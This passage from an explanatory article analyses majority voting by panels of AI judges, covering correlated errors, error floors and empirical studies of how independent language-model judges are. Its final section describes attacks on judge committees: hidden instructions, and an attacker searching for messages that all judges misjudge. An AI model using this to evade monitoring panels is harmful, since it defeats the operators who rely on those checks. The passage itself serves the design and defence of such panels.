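A majority vote of three independent voters with this accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time. The first panel does much worse and the third much better, but no statistic computed from pairs of voters can distinguish these two panels, because they differ in how all three voters' errors overlap. In the full list of 28 cases, Kuncheva and colleagues found that the majority beat independent voters in 12 and did worse than a single voter in five.

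An average over all items can also hide where a voter is useful. A tenth source of evidence might usually agree with the nine judges, and so add little to the effective number of votes, but still be right on most of the messages that split them 5 to 4. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) objects that the effective number of votes was not designed to detect value concentrated in a small, identifiable group of queries.

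### Independence once the item is known

Correlated errors do not require any contact between voters. If some messages are harder than others, that is enough.

Suppose 17 in 18 messages are straightforward and the rest are deceptive. Each voter misjudges 5% of the straightforward messages and 95% of the deceptive ones, which is 10% overall. If the voters err independently on any given message, their errors still have a correlation of 0.47 across all messages, because one voter's mistake makes it more likely that the message was deceptive.

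The majority of three voters is wrong 6.2% of the time, and the majority of five 5.7%. As more voters are added, the majority becomes almost certainly right about the straightforward messages and almost certainly wrong about the deceptive ones, so its error rate approaches 1/18, or 5.6%. If the voters were unconditionally independent, the majority of five would be wrong 0.86% of the time.

One version of Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent given the facts of the case, and that each voter is right more than half the time whatever those facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between these premises. Independence is plausible only if "the facts" include everything that the voters share, such as misleading evidence, but then voters are unlikely to meet the second premise in every case, because some of those facts will mislead most of them. Larger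 groups still do better under a weaker premise, that voters' chances of being right are more often a given distance above one half than the same distance below it. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are equally likely to be either.

Fortuna and Bertalanič apply this to repeated answers from one language model. For a given question, the answers are independent draws from the same distribution, so their correlation across questions measures how much the questions vary in difficulty for that model. More draws identify the model's most common answer more reliably, whether or not it is correct. Bagging and randomized smoothing need only this kind of independence, because they certify the most common answer for a single input.

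Under this assumption, the correlation does limit what voting can achieve. When there are two possible answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that voting with an unlimited number of draws changes accuracy by at most 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*). If the model's error rate *p* is 10% and the correlation *ρ* is 0.8, voting can raise accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### The floor under a common factor

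Difficulty usually varies by degrees instead of falling into two kinds. A common-factor model represents this with one number per message, *U*, which every voter shares. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, set it up as follows:

1. Draw *U* from a standard bell curve. A high value means a clear message and a low value a misleading one.
2. Give each voter a score of √*λ* × *U* + √(1 − *λ*) × *ξ*, where *ξ* is the voter's own noise, drawn from the same curve. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between two voters' scores.
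3. Count the voter as wrong if its score is below Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*), the point on the bell curve with a share *p* of the values below it. Each voter then errs with probability *p*, whatever *λ* is.

Once *U* is known, the voters err independently. With very many of them, their private noise cancels out and the majority is wrong whenever √*λ* × *U* alone is below the threshold. The error rate therefore approaches

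Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) / √*λ*)

which is above zero for every positive *λ*. For voters who err 10% of the time, the formula gives these floors:

| Correlation of scores, *λ* | Correlation of errors, *ρ* | Upper limit on effective votes | Lowest error rate of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 9.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 3.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 6.9% |

At *λ* = 0.5, a majority of five voters is wrong about 5.5% of the time, and adding voters never brings this below 3.5%. A majority of three independent voters would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, even though the effective-votes formula counts a large panel as four independent voters. Putting the effective number into Condorcet's theorem would therefore overstate the panel's accuracy.

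Turkmen and colleagues prove that, when the two answers are equally common, the floor holds even for the best possible way of combining the votes, which uses the exact distribution of the errors. If 70% of a huge panel votes "spam", either the message is spam and 30% of the judges are wrong, or it is legitimate and 70% are wrong. Determining which is true would require evidence beyond the votes that does not depend on the same factor.

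Shared error also weakens strict rules. If five judges each wrongly approve 10% of bad payments, they would unanimously approve one bad payment in 100,000 if they were independent, but about one in 170 at *λ* = 0.5. As *λ* approaches 1, every threshold gives the same result as asking a single judge. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) allows the correlation to differ between good and bad cases, and shows that unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence than a split vote. This can happen when the judges tend to wrongly approve the same bad cases, while one or two of them usually object to a good one.

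The floor depends on the assumed bell curve as well as the correlation. The example with one deceptive message in 18 has an error correlation of 0.47, close to that in the last row of the table, but its floor is 5.6% rather than 6.9%. A designer who fits a common-factor model to test results therefore has an estimate of the floor, not a proof.

### Premises to enforce and premises to estimate

| Guarantee | Premise | Can a designer enforce it? |
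|---|---|---|
| The verdict cannot change while corruption stays within the budget | Each corrupted item reaches a limited number of votes, and the other votes stay as they were | Yes, by separating data, inputs and votes; with outside suppliers, only as far as the list of shared sources is complete |
| The same, with a stated chance of error | Independent draws that the attacker cannot predict, as well as limited reach | Yes, with a sound random number generator |
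| The majority errs at most *pk*/⌈*k*/2⌉ of the time | Each of *k* voters (an odd number) errs at most a share *p* of the time | No; tests on labelled items estimate *p* |
| The majority's error rate approaches zero as voters are added | Independent errors, and voters who are each right more than half the time by a fixed amount | No; sealed votes remove influence between voters but not shared causes |
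| The majority's error rate approaches a known floor | A common-factor model with the right shape and correlation | No; both come from test data |
| The attacker probably controls few voters | Independent compromise, and a low chance of compromise for each voter | Partly, with different code, passwords and administrators; the chance itself remains a judgement |

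## How independent are AI judges in practice?

Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, which different people had written to the same specification, on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models probably have more in common than those programs did, since their developers use similar methods and overlapping training text.

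Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Measuring a panel's independence therefore requires comparing how often its members agree when wrong with how often they would agree by chance.

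### Nine judges on 3,000 items

Guneet Kohli made that comparison in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven companies and 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

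| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between two judges' errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes from ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

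On MNLI, the vote of nine judges was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, a difference within the noise. On the other two datasets, the vote was less accurate than the best judge. An operator who already knew which judge was best would have gained nothing by consulting the other eight, but identifying the best judge requires labelled items.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%) and wrong on 29. Independent judges of the same skill would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed unanimously. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

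Adding more judges helped little. Five judges averaged 1.96 effective votes on MNLI and nine reached 2.18. If the correlation stayed the same, no number of judges could exceed about 2.6. Removing any one of six judges made the majority slightly more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges.

The effective number also stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' output more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

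### What the comparison with independence measures

To predict how accurate the judges would be if they were independent, Kohli simulated each judge's votes from its own record of mistakes. The simulation used separate records for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, to account for some items being harder than others. This adjustment explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI with three levels of disagreement, and 13.5% with ten.

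Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of which items are hard for models. If people agree about an item that misleads every model, the simulation counts the shared mistake as a lack of independence, although the judges might still be independent once the item is known, in the sense described in the previous section. The majority is wrong on that item whether or not the judges are independent in this sense.

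Another difficulty is that some answers scored as wrong against the human labels are reasonable minority readings. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the data on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's wrong answer.

But ambiguity does not explain the whole result. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two replies and the correct choice is fixed in advance. The panel had 1.99 effective votes there, and its majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge.

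The human figures of about four to six effective votes probably overstate the advantage of a human panel over a panel of models, because Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the same hundred labels that determined the correct answer. On AlphaNLI, which has two options, the majority's answer is correct by definition, so most of the hundred labels for an item can never be wrong, whereas most models can be wrong about the same item.

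### Approvals, legal questions and estimates

Li and Hai collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes, the kind an approval panel casts, from 28 models. The models judged whether claims had support, mathematical solutions were correct, programs worked and answers were true. Li and Hai then estimated the correlation between the models' underlying scores, which is *λ* in the common-factor model. For open models from different families, it averaged 0.58 when the right decision was to approve and 0.60 when it was to reject.

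If that model holds, each judge errs 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.60, adding more judges cannot bring the majority's error rate below about 4.9%. The averages leave out pairs in which a judge approved or rejected almost everything, because their correlation cannot be estimated.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 reached 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one.

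Shared errors only partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model. The vote also weighted all 15 models equally, although their accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. It still beat their average of about 75% by almost ten points. Faulty questions also contributed. Some of the hardest referred to a document the models had not received or a ruling issued after their training, and one had a self-contradictory answer option.

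The source of shared error is easier to see in numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) analysed 2.5 million answers to numerical estimation questions. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. The deviations were uncorrelated, so repeated answers from one model behaved like independent draws. But the average error on each question, which averaging more answers cannot remove, accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors.

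Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. Different models also shared much of the bias. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key would also make the errors correlate, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in only 5.5% of the questions, too few to explain most of the correlation.

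### Does it help to mix model families?

Designers often try to make a panel more independent by choosing models from different companies. The evidence is mixed:

| Source | What it compares | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud, three image datasets | correlation of accuracy across questions | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, MNLI | correlation of errors | 0.436 | 0.389 |

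Bugaud tested 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images, and found that models in the same family clearly tended to make similar errors. Clustering the models by their errors alone roughly recovered the families. But several models in the same family were near copies of each other. Three were versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with different additional training, and two were the same Molmo model with different prompts.

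Kohli's panel had only two pairs of judges from the same model family, and its three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tested nine small models and found no advantage in using models of different origins. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than independent errors would predict, by 10.3 percentage points for pairs with the same pretraining lineage and 11.6 points for pairs with different lineages. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after allowing for the models' ability and the task, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish related pairs from other pairs.

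The ability of AI judges may matter more than their origin. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of its relative Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that comparison also counted agreement on correct answers, and two accurate models must often agree because both are usually right. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite more direct evidence from Kim and colleagues, who found that capable models have more strongly correlated errors.

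The results are consistent if the family effect is strong among near copies and weak among models that share only a developer. In Li and Hai's most extreme case, one model answered the same question several times. The median correlation between its scores was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Replacing repeated answers with different models therefore gives a panel some new information, but the remaining correlation is high. Bugaud found an average correlation of 0.53 between families on one dataset. At that level, the formula in the previous section would give at most 1.9 effective votes, however many families were on the panel. Bugaud's own estimates of 2.5 to 3.6 effective votes for all 17 models use a different formula.

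Choosing one model per family did not improve panels in direct tests. When Kohli kept the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number was 1.93, compared with an average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Bugaud's panel of eight, one from each family, matched the accuracy of all 17 models on one dataset and came within 0.07 and 0.74 points on the other two, while using less computation.

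Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by a modest 6.6% compared with teams made from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team made only of that mixture's most accurate model.

### How much do better voting rules recover?

A designer can also keep the same judges and change how the system combines their answers. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy. The baseline is a plain majority vote for Kohli and for Rozza and colleagues, and a vote weighted by accuracy for Bugaud.

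| Method | Source | Needs labelled items? | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate each judge's error pattern from agreement | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | no | −1.3 to +0.8 |
| Weight judges by accuracy | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | yes | 0 to +0.2 |
| Choose weights that offset correlated errors | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | yes | −2.5 to +1.4 |
| Combine each family's votes first | Bugaud | yes | −0.60 to +0.16 |
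| Reduce the weight of large or weak families | Bugaud | yes | +0.17 to +0.31 |
| Train a program to score each candidate answer | Bugaud | yes | +0.61 to +2.45 |
| Sample several answers per model and estimate reliability from agreement | Rozza and colleagues | no | +13.9 |
| The same, with an added term for shared errors | Rozza and colleagues | no | +13.2 to +13.4 |

Combining the votes within each model family first helped most on questions where the best model was right but the weighted vote was wrong. These questions made up 1.5% to 6.5% of each dataset, and the method raised accuracy on them from zero to between 18% and 26%. On two of the three datasets, its losses on other questions outweighed these gains, partly because it gave weak families too much influence.

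The large gain reported by Rozza and colleagues came from a pool of models with very unequal accuracy. A plain majority of the nine models was right 63.0% of the time, and the best single model 75.0%. Counting how often each model gave each answer, instead of using only its top choice, raised the vote's accuracy to 71.4%, and weighting the models by estimated reliability raised it to 76.9%. Most of the improvement over the best model came from arithmetic problems, where a model that was weak overall did best. Adding a term for shared errors made the result slightly worse.

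Kohli's judges were closer in ability, with accuracies from 64.4% to 71.8% on MNLI, so weighting had less room to improve the vote. Weights proportional to such similar accuracies are also nearly equal. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for missing independence, but that claim is broader than the evidence supports. Rozza and colleagues' vote and Bugaud's trained program both beat the best single model by learning which answers to trust, without changing the correlation between the models.

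Choosing the right voting threshold can matter more than modelling the correlation between judges. Li and Hai measured a loss that weighted wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals by their severity. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Setting the number of required approvals to suit those weights, while still assuming independence, lowered the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations lowered it further, to 50.77.

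In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but changed the shared part of the error by less than 1%. The agents agreed much more closely but were not much more accurate, so an observer who treated their agreement as evidence would become more confident without good reason.

Giving the judges outside evidence worked better. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) changed numbers or names in true statements and asked three small models to judge the results. Without references, all three models accepted a false statement 3.13 times as often as they would if their errors were independent when a number was wrong, and 18.13 times as often when a name was wrong. With trusted references, there was no false statement that all three accepted.

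The judges' errors were about as correlated for names as for numbers, with average correlations of 0.368 and 0.402, even though the ratio for names was about six times as high. The ratio depends heavily on how often each judge errs. Three judges who each miss half of the false statements would all miss 12.5% of them if their errors were independent, so the ratio cannot exceed 4. If each misses 10%, the expected share is 0.1% and the ratio can reach 100.

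The references in the main test were trustworthy by design. When the references came from an ordinary search method, the judges still accepted fewer false statements than they did without references, but they also rejected more true ones. Giving every judge the same reference also creates a new shared source, and an attacker who can falsify it may change every vote at once.

### Shared errors and shared attacks

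These correlations describe mistakes the judges made without anyone tampering with them. Zhou and Lin planted false statements but did not try to manipulate the judges. A designer therefore cannot use the results to determine how many votes one attack would change, which a certificate requires.

Judges that make similar errors might still respond differently to a hidden instruction, because their developers trained them to resist different tricks, while judges with unrelated errors might all obey it. Maloyan's attacks succeeded far less often against a mixed committee than against one vulnerable judge, which suggests that attacks do not always carry over from one judge to another. But the success rate against a committee does not show how many members' verdicts each attack changed.

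Testing each judge separately would not show how often an attack changes several judges' verdicts at once, just as individual error rates do not show how often judges err together. An attack that changes the verdict of each of the mail service's nine judges in 20% of attempts might never change more than two verdicts at once, or it might change all nine in the same 20% of attempts.

An attacker who can choose what the judges read can still exploit the errors they naturally share. He does not need to change any judge's behaviour if he can find a message that they all misjudge. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on 29 of 1,000 items, none of which was designed to deceive them. A spammer who can send many variants and see which ones arrive could search for such messages and reuse them.

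To measure how many votes a single attack can change, a designer would have to run a set of attacks against every judge and record which votes each one changed. The largest number changed by any one attack would be a lower bound, because an untried attack might change more.
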